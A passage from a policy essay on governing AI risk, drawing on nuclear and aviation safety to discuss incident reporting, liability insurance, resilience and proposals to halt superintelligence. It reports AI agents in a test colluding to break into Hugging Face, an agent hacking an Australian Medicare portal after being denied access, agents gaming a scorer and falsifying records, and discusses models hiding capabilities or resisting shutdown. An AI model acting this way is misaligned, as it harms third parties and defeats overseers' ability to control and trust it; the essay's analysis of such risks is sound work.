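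President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. It concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. But it also criticised their training, the confusing control room, and the failure of the manufacturer and the NRC to learn from Davis-Besse. The NRC then required plants to display the valve's actual position and train operators better, and it set up an office to study operating experience.

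The nuclear power industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares lessons between them. When one company ignored its warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs as a result (Trout, 2024, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*).

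### Two break-ins in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face began with a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test and intended each agent to work alone without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages anyway and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents gained control of parts of Hugging Face's internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

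The other break-in happened three weeks earlier, but the public learned of it much later. OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after the portal denied it access to some information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

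The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and from government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | July 11–13 | June 18 (June 19 in Australia) |
| OpenAI discovers it | July 19 (alert), July 20 (link to Hugging Face) | By August 12 |
| OpenAI tells those affected | July 20 | September 10 |
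| Public disclosure | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI | September 24 by Australia's prime minister |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported it to the police before it knew whose AI was responsible. Its investigators had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that they first tried commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators switched to an openly published model they could run themselves. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders better access to OpenAI's models.

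OpenAI discovered the attack after an alert about suspicious activity on its own systems. Its staff investigated and found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. OpenAI then stopped the tests, shut down the model that had driven most of the attack and cut back its research systems' connections to the internet. It also extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

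The Medicare case went much worse. OpenAI found it only in a review of old records started after the Hugging Face attack, and then took about four weeks to tell anyone in Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had been "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI emailed its notice to a public inbox for reporting security flaws, and staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible, first saw it 36 hours later. They took the portal offline on September 15. The prime minister's office heard on September 19, nine days after the email.

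OpenAI also disclosed six other cases of misbehaving agents in September, and Anthropic has reported incidents during its own cybersecurity evaluations. By then, OpenAI had said it would publish cases ready for disclosure within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within 12. The Medicare notice was late by that standard, although the case may have needed more than a minor investigation.

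### An investigation on the company's terms

OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face attack itself, with the security firm CrowdStrike, and no public body with the NTSB's powers did. OpenAI also invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

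OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that the agents had broken in to obtain solutions to the test. The outside researchers, Wijk and colleagues, found instead that many of the agents could already produce the required answers. The agents were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. Hiding the answers better would not have removed that motive.

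The investigation also had limits that an airline could not impose on the NTSB. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove any non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues reviewed mainly the week from July 7 to July 13, and the company's handling of the incident was outside their scope. They also admit that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their wording and redactions. They stand by their findings and say that, apart from the redactions they marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

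The missing part was an explanation of why earlier warnings had no effect, which Kemeny's commission had found most instructive. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI has disclosed some of these events but is still reviewing its response. METR has since called for independent investigations into root causes. The Decoder reports that investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

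### The Australian rapid review

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led a review of the Medicare incident, and on November 10 the government accepted all 18 recommendations. One was to consider mandatory reporting, within a fixed time, of cyber incidents caused by AI agents and of other behaviour that a developer did not intend. Companies can currently choose whether to disclose such cases. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report break-ins by their agents.

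The government has not said how much time companies would have to report an incident, and it also matters when that period starts. Under a 72-hour limit like the one in New York's law, OpenAI would have had to report by about August 15 if the period began when it documented the incident. Australia would have found out almost four weeks sooner, but still 58 days after the break-in. A deadline that runs from discovery doesn't make companies discover incidents sooner, and it could even reward them for not looking. The reporting duty therefore needs to be paired with a duty to monitor agents.

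Piper Alderman adds that the review recommended exploring legal protection for those who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities, and considering criminal law reform for serious misconduct. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* describes one option as an offence of failing to prevent an AI model from doing harm. Protecting those who report and criminalising misconduct conflict if a company fears that its report will be used as evidence in a prosecution.

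Aviation separates reporting from punishment. Near-miss reports go to NASA, and the FAA punishes violations that it learns of by other means. Australia could similarly protect what a company reports promptly while letting police gather their own evidence. It would also need to protect individual employees. A pilot can report a near miss without the airline's permission, but an engineer who reports one at an AI company may lose their job.

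### When there is no second attempt

Reporting, investigation, liability and insurance all depend on society surviving the accident, and a permanent loss of control over AI might leave nobody able to change the rules. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people will have to succeed on their first attempt with an AI capable of killing everyone. Engineers in other fields have usually failed many times before succeeding.

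Defenders of learning from accidents reply that large failures have smaller precursors. Flight 514 and Three Mile Island support them, since each followed a near miss of almost exactly the same kind. The NRC has used this idea since 1979 by calculating how close each notable equipment failure came to damaging a reactor core. In 2002, inspectors at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor vessel's lid. The NRC's analysts estimated a chance of about 1 in 170 that this condition would have led to core damage, so the NRC could treat the event as a serious failure even though no accident had occurred.

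The Hugging Face attack had precursors too:

- On May 12, an agent in a training run left a message asking other agents for a file.
- In late May, OpenAI staff saw an agent exchanging messages and cases of forbidden internet access.
- On June 18, an agent broke into the Medicare portal.
- On June 27, a security alert led staff to agents in a cybersecurity test, but they advised that there was no need to stop it.
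- On July 5, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. They repaired it, and the tests resumed on July 7.

There was plenty of warning, but it did not reach the people who needed it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the leaders handling the July 5 incident either did not know about the agents' messages or did not see their significance, although another team had noticed the messages weeks earlier. The Babcock & Wilcox memo failed to prevent Three Mile Island for a similar reason. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the attack. This is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the monitoring after it knew what to look for.

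A shared system for reporting near misses might have helped other companies too. METR already keeps a collection of incidents and says that some come from private reports by companies (METR, 2026). This resembles NASA's system in that METR can't punish anyone. But companies choose what to send, and no regulator has to respond.

Precursors are most informative about the early stages of a disaster. Suppose a company has three barriers between its agents and a lasting loss of control. In one year, agents get past the first barrier 100 times and the second five times, but never the third. The company can estimate that the second barrier fails about one time in 20. It knows very little about the third, because even a barrier that fails half the time has a 1 in 32 chance of holding five times in a row. The next model may also be better at getting past all three.

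A second weakness is that AI agents can interfere with the evidence. Air accident investigators don't face this problem with flight recorders, but Wijk and colleagues found false entries in roughly 7% of the agent records they evaluated. These entries were small in scale, and the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer. An agent could use the same ability to fool human investigators, in which case the most dangerous precursors would be the least likely to appear in a report.

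The precursor argument therefore gives good reason to expect warnings about AI misuse and clumsy attempts to evade control, but much weaker reason to expect them about a capable model that hides its first attempts. A regulator could partly compensate by treating a serious near miss as if the attempt had succeeded and requiring the company to fix the cause before continuing.

### Are some accidents unavoidable?

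The sociologist Charles Perrow drew a bleaker lesson from Three Mile Island, arguing in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, meaning their parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see at the time. They are also tightly coupled, meaning one failure quickly leads to the next and leaves little time to work out what is happening. Perrow considered universities complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely disrupts the others. He considered dams tightly coupled but fairly simple, and nuclear plants both complex and tightly coupled.

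On this view, extra safety devices can make matters worse, because each one adds new ways for the parts to interact. Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear power, since its accidents could be catastrophic and there were other ways to make electricity.

OpenAI's test environment fits part of Perrow's description because a precaution against one danger connected agents that were supposed to be isolated. The company had given its agents access to a shared internal service partly so that they would not need to contact the internet directly, and the agents used that service to find each other.

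Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, answered Perrow by studying organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few accidents. They found that crews on American aircraft carriers trained constantly, treated small errors as signs of larger problems, and let even junior sailors stop a landing if something looked wrong. The researchers called the organisations they studied "high-reliability organisations" and argued that good practice could make up for much of the danger in the technology.

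The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He expected the record to favour the Berkeley group but found more support for Perrow. In one case from the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota saw an intruder, probably a bear, climbing a fence. He shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin set off the wrong alarm, which was the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway.

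The Berkeley research helps explain what happened at OpenAI on June 27. The staff had traced an alert to a particular test and could have stopped that test. A carrier crew would probably have halted operations before investigating. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule moves towards that practice, although following it will be disruptive if most alerts are false. But Perrow's point about speed still applies, because about 700 agents had joined the attack within three days of the first message on their main message board. Faster agents could leave even staff with good safety habits too little time to intervene.

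### Making the developer pay

A developer has more reason to act on early warnings if it must pay for the damage that follows. In most accident cases, the victim has to prove that somebody was careless, which would be hard when nobody fully understands why a model acted as it did. Trout proposes rules borrowed from nuclear power. A developer would be liable for a catastrophe without proof of carelessness, but its liability would be capped. No other company would be liable, and the developer would have to buy insurance.

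The nuclear rules date from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed because companies would not build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. The operator of a large American reactor must now carry $500 million in private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all such reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. Congress has promised to consider further compensation if that money runs out.

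Nuclear plant owners have a reason to watch each other because each may have to pay for another's accident. Insurers have a reason to watch them too, and American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that provides the private cover, sends engineers to inspect plants and recommend improvements. Trout expects AI insurers to do the same. They would have too few past catastrophes to set prices from statistics, so they would have to study how a catastrophe could happen and monitor the developers they covered.

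Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million, well within their limit. But Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima accident would cost 21.5 trillion yen (about $190 billion at the time). That is roughly 12 times what the American system could pay. Critics of Price-Anderson call the limit a hidden subsidy, because the public bears the risk above it. Trout replies that bankruptcy limits what any company can pay, so a high limit with compulsory insurance is better than unlimited liability that nobody can collect.

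In a hypothetical example, a developer has $20 billion in assets and a model with a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage. A safeguard that costs $40 million a year would halve that chance. The table compares what the safeguard saves when different amounts are at stake, assuming the insurer charges exactly the expected loss.

| Who bears the loss | Largest possible loss | Expected yearly loss | Saved by the safeguard |
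|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $500 billion | $500 million | $250 million |
| The developer without insurance | $20 billion | $20 million | $10 million |
| An insurer, if the law caps liability at $100 billion and requires full cover | $100 billion | $100 million | $50 million |

The safeguard is worth buying for society, but an uninsured developer would have to spend $40 million to save $10 million. With compulsory insurance, the safeguard would cut the developer's premium by $50 million, so the developer would buy it. It would still reject a safeguard that cost $100 million, even though that would also be worthwhile for society.

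Insurance only works this well if the insurer knows the probability of disaster. An estimate of one in 10,000 would make the premium $10 million, and an estimate of one in 100 would make it $1 billion. Estimates of AI risk can easily differ by a factor of 100. The insurer would also need enough money to pay the claim. Private insurers offer $500 million of coverage for a nuclear site, and the developer in the example would need 200 times as much.

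Trout suggests that governments would have to cover losses too large for insurers, and he does not claim that insurance can replace regulation. Government cover would help pay for a disaster on Fukushima's scale, but it could not undo a million deaths in a pandemic. After human extinction there would be nobody to compensate or sue. The prospect of paying afterwards therefore cannot deter a developer from risking extinction any more strongly than from risking an accident that would bankrupt the company.

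### What insurers cover now

Insurers have so far been wary. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. Since 2023, the Lloyd's insurance market has required standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously disrupt a country. Insurers worry particularly about losses that hit many customers at once, because one flaw in a popular model could cause thousands of claims.

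Some insurers do sell cover for smaller AI failures. Munich Re has offered insurance against AI systems that perform worse than promised since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling policies backed by Lloyd's insurers in 2025 for losses from errors such as a chatbot's false statements. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. This combination is the closest to what Trout has in mind. These products mostly protect businesses that use AI. An insurer that covers a shop's chatbot has no right to inspect how OpenAI contains an unreleased model, and little reason to do so.

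## Ordinary regulation, resilience or a halt to development

Audits, incident reports and compulsory insurance all leave companies free to develop more capable AI. Some researchers think governments should mostly accept this and concentrate on protecting computer networks, hospitals and laboratories from whatever people do with the technology. Others want governments to forbid the most capable systems. The two groups disagree mainly about whether people can keep control of AI by ordinary means.

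### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for ordinary methods. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously, but over decades. They expect people to stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Their second essay for the institute, published in May 2026, explains what they would count as drastic.

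In their view, a measure needs a stronger justification the more of these three features it has: it is precautionary, it burdens people not directly responsible, or it bypasses normal lawmaking. This applies especially if something less restrictive would also work. The June letter to Anthropic had all three features. Illinois's audit law arguably has the first two, since developers must pay for audits even if nobody has misused their models, but legislators passed it in the normal way. A reactor licence is precautionary too, so the test helps rank measures but doesn't separate routine ones from extraordinary ones.

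Kapoor and Narayanan argue mainly against nonproliferation, which means preventing harm by limiting who can get a dangerous technology. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken an international inspection agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Inspectors could at least monitor a physical bottleneck, the enriched uranium that a bomb needs. AI has no equivalent, since the main techniques are public and, by Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate, the best models are "at most a few months" ahead of what anyone can obtain.

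A government that wanted to keep a dangerous ability from criminals for longer would have to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download, and perhaps customers' access to closed ones. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such controls to say where they would stop. As a warning, they cite the 1990s, when the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. But the example favors their argument, because encryption mostly protects people. Governments also restrict access to dangerous pathogens, and few people want those rules rolled back.

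Nonproliferation could also make accidents and attacks worse. If only a few companies are allowed to build advanced models, thousands of products will depend on the same ones, and an attacker who finds a flaw in one model can attack every product that uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A country that relied on keeping models scarce would be unprepared if somebody stole one.

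### Protecting the targets

Their alternative is resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They prefer it partly because a model often lacks the information to determine what its output is for. A persuasive email it writes could be advertising or part of a fraud, but an email filter or a browser can detect a suspicious link whoever wrote the message.

Their best example is computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet, software companies tested their products better, repaired flaws faster and paid outsiders to report them. Governments did not ration computers. For years, anyone has been able to download "fuzzers", programs that feed software strange inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers find flaws at a scale no human can match. Defenders benefited because they could run the same tools as attackers, with deeper access to their own systems.

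Kapoor and Narayanan point out that getting the information is only one obstacle to making biological weapons. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and most of the AI-assisted novices in Hong and colleagues' trial still failed at the laboratory work. Governments can require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to look for gaps by attempting an attack. These precautions also work against attackers who don't use AI.

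Most of the resilience measures in the 2025 essay, including incident reporting, early warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers, would help however AI develops. Others, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course.

Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that governments have been poor at the ordinary policymaking that resilience requires. Congress would have to provide money, agencies would have to cooperate, and thousands of schools, hospitals and power companies would have to act on the agencies' advice. A president can restrict one AI company much more easily. They would still rather improve the ordinary process, but this difficulty weakens their comparison of resilience with restrictions, because a restriction that works for three months may be better than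 a defence programme that Congress never funds.

### Have defenders kept up?

Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills that Anthropic announced in April 2026, was an early test of these ideas. According to *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026), Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the security company Palo Alto Networks used a private version to find and fix flaws before attackers could exploit them. They may have needed only a few weeks' head start.

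This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that defenders need powerful AI, but the defenders had a head start only because Anthropic had restricted access. An attacker and a defender with the same model will tend to find the same flaws, so it matters a lot who looks first. If a program has 20 serious flaws and the model can find 18, defenders who repair those 18 leave little for an attacker using that model. A hospital that takes a year to install the repairs loses this advantage, and publishing a repair can even show attackers where the flaw was.

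Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could give defenders time, so briefly restricting a release can be part of resilience. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restricted releases could concentrate power in a few companies and agencies, and draw money away from repairing the weak systems that make attacks damaging.

The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence for both sides. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the company's investigators turned to Chinese models after safety filters blocked their work. Frustration over this led more than 40 companies and other organisations to form an alliance to share open security tools. But the attackers were AI agents that took control of parts of an AI company's systems within days. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that better automated flaw-finding tends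 to favour defenders. After Mythos and GPT-6 Astra, that seems plausible for a large software company but doubtful for a school or a small town.

Their claim about open models also needs qualifying. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months. An earlier Epoch study, using different methods, put the gap at about a year. These are averages over general tests, and the lag can be longer for a particular dangerous skill. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its weights, were furthest behind on software engineering and cyber tasks. Both Epoch estimates predate Mythos, so the gap in hacking ability may now be larger or smaller than "a few months".

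A lag of a few months is long enough to patch a browser but far too short to prepare for a new pathogen. Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and better infrastructure have long lead times, and they consider perfect resilience to pathogens nearly impossible. If preparation takes three years and restrictions delay the spread of a dangerous ability by three months, the restrictions cover a twelfth of the time needed. This is a good reason to start building biological defences now, as Kapoor and Narayanan recommend. The long lead times also make open release riskier, because nobody can recall a published model if the defences prove inadequate.

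### Dangers that nobody foresaw

The American journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of the comparison between AI and earlier technologies, especially for jobs and growth. But in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) asks what follows if the comparison is wrong and AI begins to build better AI. Cars changed the world, he writes, but "they did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". In Kapoor and Narayanan's summary, he argues that AI is abnormal because it can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers did not expect, and that this justifies letting governments keep some products off the market.

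*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* answers that powerful technologies, from cars to social media, have always had unpredictable effects on society. This is true, but the effects of cars built up over decades as people bought them and cities changed. A model may be able to break into a bank's computers as soon as its training ends. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so slow adoption offers little protection against this kind of surprise.

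Thompson's argument is less helpful for designing a rule. A legislature can't list abilities that nobody has foreseen, and tests often miss them. Probably the best it can do is require broad testing and staged releases of new models, and give an agency the power to act on what it finds. Kapoor and Narayanan rank early testing fairly low on their scale of extraordinary measures, so the practical disagreement may be smaller than it appears from the argument over the word "normal".

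### When the danger is the AI itself

Resilience to misuse works largely because defenders can use AI as capable as the attacker's. If defenders can't trust their own AI, they can't count on equally capable help. Better-protected servers would still make it harder for an AI agent to escape.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic loss of control a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further observations resolved the uncertainty. But astronomers could watch YR4 without bringing it any closer, whereas companies learn how more capable AI behaves mostly by building it.

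They also argue that organisations give a system power only after it has behaved well in less important work. For example, a robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips quickly would soon be taken out of service. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack partly fits this account, since it shut down the model most responsible and tightened its controls. But the agents in that attack took authority over Hugging Face's servers that nobody had given them, and they did so during a test, before any customer could decide whether to trust them.

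### The case for a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit co-founded by Yudkowsky, wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argue that developers train AI systems but can't choose the goals that result. They argue that a superintelligence would have reason to gather resources and prevent anyone from switching it off, whatever its goals were. On this view, a licensing agency would be useless because nobody knows what evidence would justify a licence.

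MIRI researchers published a draft treaty in November 2025 under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. At typical efficiency, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a developer could not easily break the limit with a small hidden cluster. People could keep using existing models.

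The draft would also restrict research into better training methods, which is its most intrusive provision. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^24 in about four and a half years. A limit on computing alone would therefore weaken steadily unless governments also slowed the research. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that enforcement would become harsher as training required less computing. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that countries might have to destroy an illegal data centre by force if diplomacy failed.

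The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence makes a broader and vaguer demand. It was organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. According to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), its supporters ranged from Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, to the political strategist Steve Bannon. They want the development of superintelligence prohibited until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in", as quoted by Bernie Sanders's Senate office (2026). This would reverse the burden of proof. The statement doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus or how to measure public support, so two signatories could disagree about when to lift the ban.

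Legislators have since turned the idea into bills. In September 2026, Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence permanently and pausing advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill but that it was unlikely to pass Congress. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a ban drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills of this type rarely become law.

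### Which premises are in dispute

The argument for a halt starts from the premise that nobody knows how to control AI much more capable than people. A weak form of this is hard to deny, because no developer has demonstrated a reliable method. Sobel makes a stronger claim in PoliticsHome, that nobody would control a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this and consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent. They expect people to keep control by limiting what AI systems may do and monitoring them, much as a company controls its staff. That could work for systems somewhat more capable than people, but it is less convincing the larger the gap.

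A second premise is that one failure could be final. This is true by definition of a permanent loss of control, but people disagree about whether near misses like those of 2026 would give enough warning first.

The claim that developers struggle to foresee what a new model will be able to do is less disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI methods could improve suddenly, and deny only that the economy would change as fast. If abilities can jump, a government would have to stop development well short of the dangerous level, because the next model might far exceed it. But this unpredictability doesn't show that AI is uncontrollable.

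### Licences and conditional rules

A government could take a middle course between ordinary regulation and a halt by licensing advanced AI and keeping the power to pause it. After Mythos, Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, suggested making companies prove models safe before release, as drug companies must with new medicines. Leicht and Phillips-Robins object that a process with unknown standards would probably not make anyone much safer, and might reward companies for good relations with the government. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the Sanders-Casar bill would go further, requiring companies to submit plans before development and obtain approval before release.

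A narrower power would leave companies free to work until an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a proposal to let a British minister order data centres to shut down as a last resort. Such an order would be useful against an attack in progress if officials noticed the attack in time.

Conditional rules set the response in advance, as companies' capability thresholds do. Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely on AI risk, calls company promises of this kind "if-then commitments". A law could extend the idea from single models to the whole industry. For example, if testers found that AI agents could keep running on outside computers for a month despite attempts to remove them, the law would halt all training above a stated size until developers could show that agents were not able to do this.

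Embryo research is an encouraging precedent. The philosopher Mary Warnock's committee proposed a 14-day limit on British experiments with human embryos when, according to a parliamentary debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days. Researchers knew the rule decades before they could break it, and British embryology flourished. But a similar limit on AI would be harder to apply, because experts disagree about how to measure an AI system's abilities, whereas anyone can count 14 days. The embryo limit also came under pressure after laboratories came close to it in 2016. In 2021, the main international society for stem cell research dropped its blanket opposition to going further.

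A trigger for halting AI development needs a generous margin. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every four months, testers measure it every six months, and officials take three months to confirm the result and issue an order. The ability could then grow for nine months after passing the trigger, to almost five times the trigger level. A legislature that wanted to halt development before the ability reached a dangerous level would have to set the trigger at about a fifth of that level, which would probably stop some harmless systems too.

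The condition for ending a pause matters just as much. A bill Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026 would halt construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Officials could enforce the halt because building sites are easy to inspect, but the halt would end once Congress passed such a law, whether or not the law worked.

### Could a law ban recursive self-improvement?

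Many people who want a halt worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which in turn designs even better AI. Casar told reporters that his bill targets this process. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes it as models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. That description is hard to turn into an enforceable rule.

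A ban on using AI in AI research "without human input" would be easy to evade. A company could have one employee approve every change an AI system proposed. At 200 changes in an eight-hour day, the employee would have 2.4 minutes for each and might approve them all without understanding any. But a ban on all use of AI in AI research would forbid programmers from using AI to fix an ordinary bug.

A ban on the ability has the opposite problem. According to Roll Call, the bill would prohibit systems with "precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive people or to modify their own functions. A broad reading could cover an agent that rewrites its own instructions or saves notes, which can be harmless. Current models can also deceive people. In their press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the sponsors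 refer instead to AI developing new AI "instead of humans". This wording is closer to the danger, but it doesn't specify how much of the work people would have to do.

The definition of superintelligence has already changed. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. A prosecutor could fairly argue that this wording applied to models already on sale. The September version covers systems that exceed human abilities across most domains. Sobel's bill defines superintelligence by its capacity to damage national security by overpowering or evading the authorities. That definition fits the danger better, but testers could hardly prove that a system has this capacity without running the experiment the law is meant to prevent.

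A workable law would probably regulate the research process. It could require a named person to approve any AI-proposed change to the training of a model above 10^25 operations, record the reasons, and be able to explain the change to an inspector. It could also cap the number of changes one person may approve in a day. Inspectors could check those records, and a company that let AI run its whole research programme would clearly break the rule. The rule would not catch experiments below the threshold or a gradual decline in how well approvers understood what they signed. It could slow recursive self-improvement and make it visible, but would not ban it.

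### The cost of each mistake

The table compares ordinary regulation with a halt in the two situations that people disagree about.

| Policy | If people can control AI by ordinary means | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regulation, with resilience | People get the benefits and suffer accidents they can recover from | People permanently lose control, and perhaps everyone dies |
| Halt | New medicines and other benefits come late or never, governments gain intrusive powers, and defenders lack better tools | People avoid disaster for as long as the halt holds, at the same cost |

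Suppose there is a probability *p* that people can't control AI by ordinary means, and that going ahead anyway would then cause a loss *L*. A halt would itself cause a loss *C*, and would prevent the disaster with probability *q*. Leaving aside recoverable accidents, the expected loss is *pL* under ordinary regulation and *C* + *p*(1 − *q*)*L* under a halt, so a halt is the better choice if *p* is greater than *C*/(*qL*).

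| Cost of the halt, as a share of *L* | Halt always works | Halt works half the time | Halt works one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | *p* above 1% | *p* above 2% | *p* above 10% |
| 5% | *p* above 5% | *p* above 10% | *p* above 50% |
| 20% | *p* above 20% | *p* above 40% | never |

Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is can therefore still disagree about a halt, if one expects it to fail or to cost more. Expert estimates of the danger also fall on both sides of most of these thresholds. Counting future generations in *L* would justify a halt at almost any probability of catastrophe, but many citizens would reject that premise.

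Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation because they think the probabilities have no sound basis. They prefer policies that do little harm if the underlying assumptions are wrong and that people with different values can accept. Transparency and better biological defences meet this standard. But they acknowledge that some measures that help in one column of the first table do harm in the other, so a government can't avoid betting on one column.

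Supporters of a halt can reply that a government can lift an unnecessary halt, but nobody can undo a permanent loss of control. This is a good reason to accept a temporary halt at a lower probability of catastrophe than a permanent halt would require. The argument is weaker, though, because governments don't reliably give up emergency powers once the reason for them has passed.

A conditional rule avoids most of the cost of a halt if AI proves controllable, but it fails if the trigger comes too late. Let *m* be the chance that the trigger comes too late when AI is uncontrollable. Ignoring the cost of a later pause, halting now is better than waiting for the trigger only if *p* is greater than *C*/(*mqL*). If a halt always works and costs 5% of *L*, this threshold is 5% when the trigger always comes too late and 25% when it comes too late one time in five. Testers can often detect hacking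 or laboratory skills early, which favours waiting for a trigger. They are much less likely to detect a model that hides what it can do, and the case for halting now depends mostly on how likely such a model is.

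## When governments leave a risk to experts, and when they take it back

Waiting for a trigger makes sense only if some agency can detect it and politicians then let the agency act. Governments have given agencies this kind of authority over reactors and aircraft, and have sometimes taken part of it back. Their reasons for both give some idea of whether they would leave AI to experts, and for how long.

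### Why legislatures delegate

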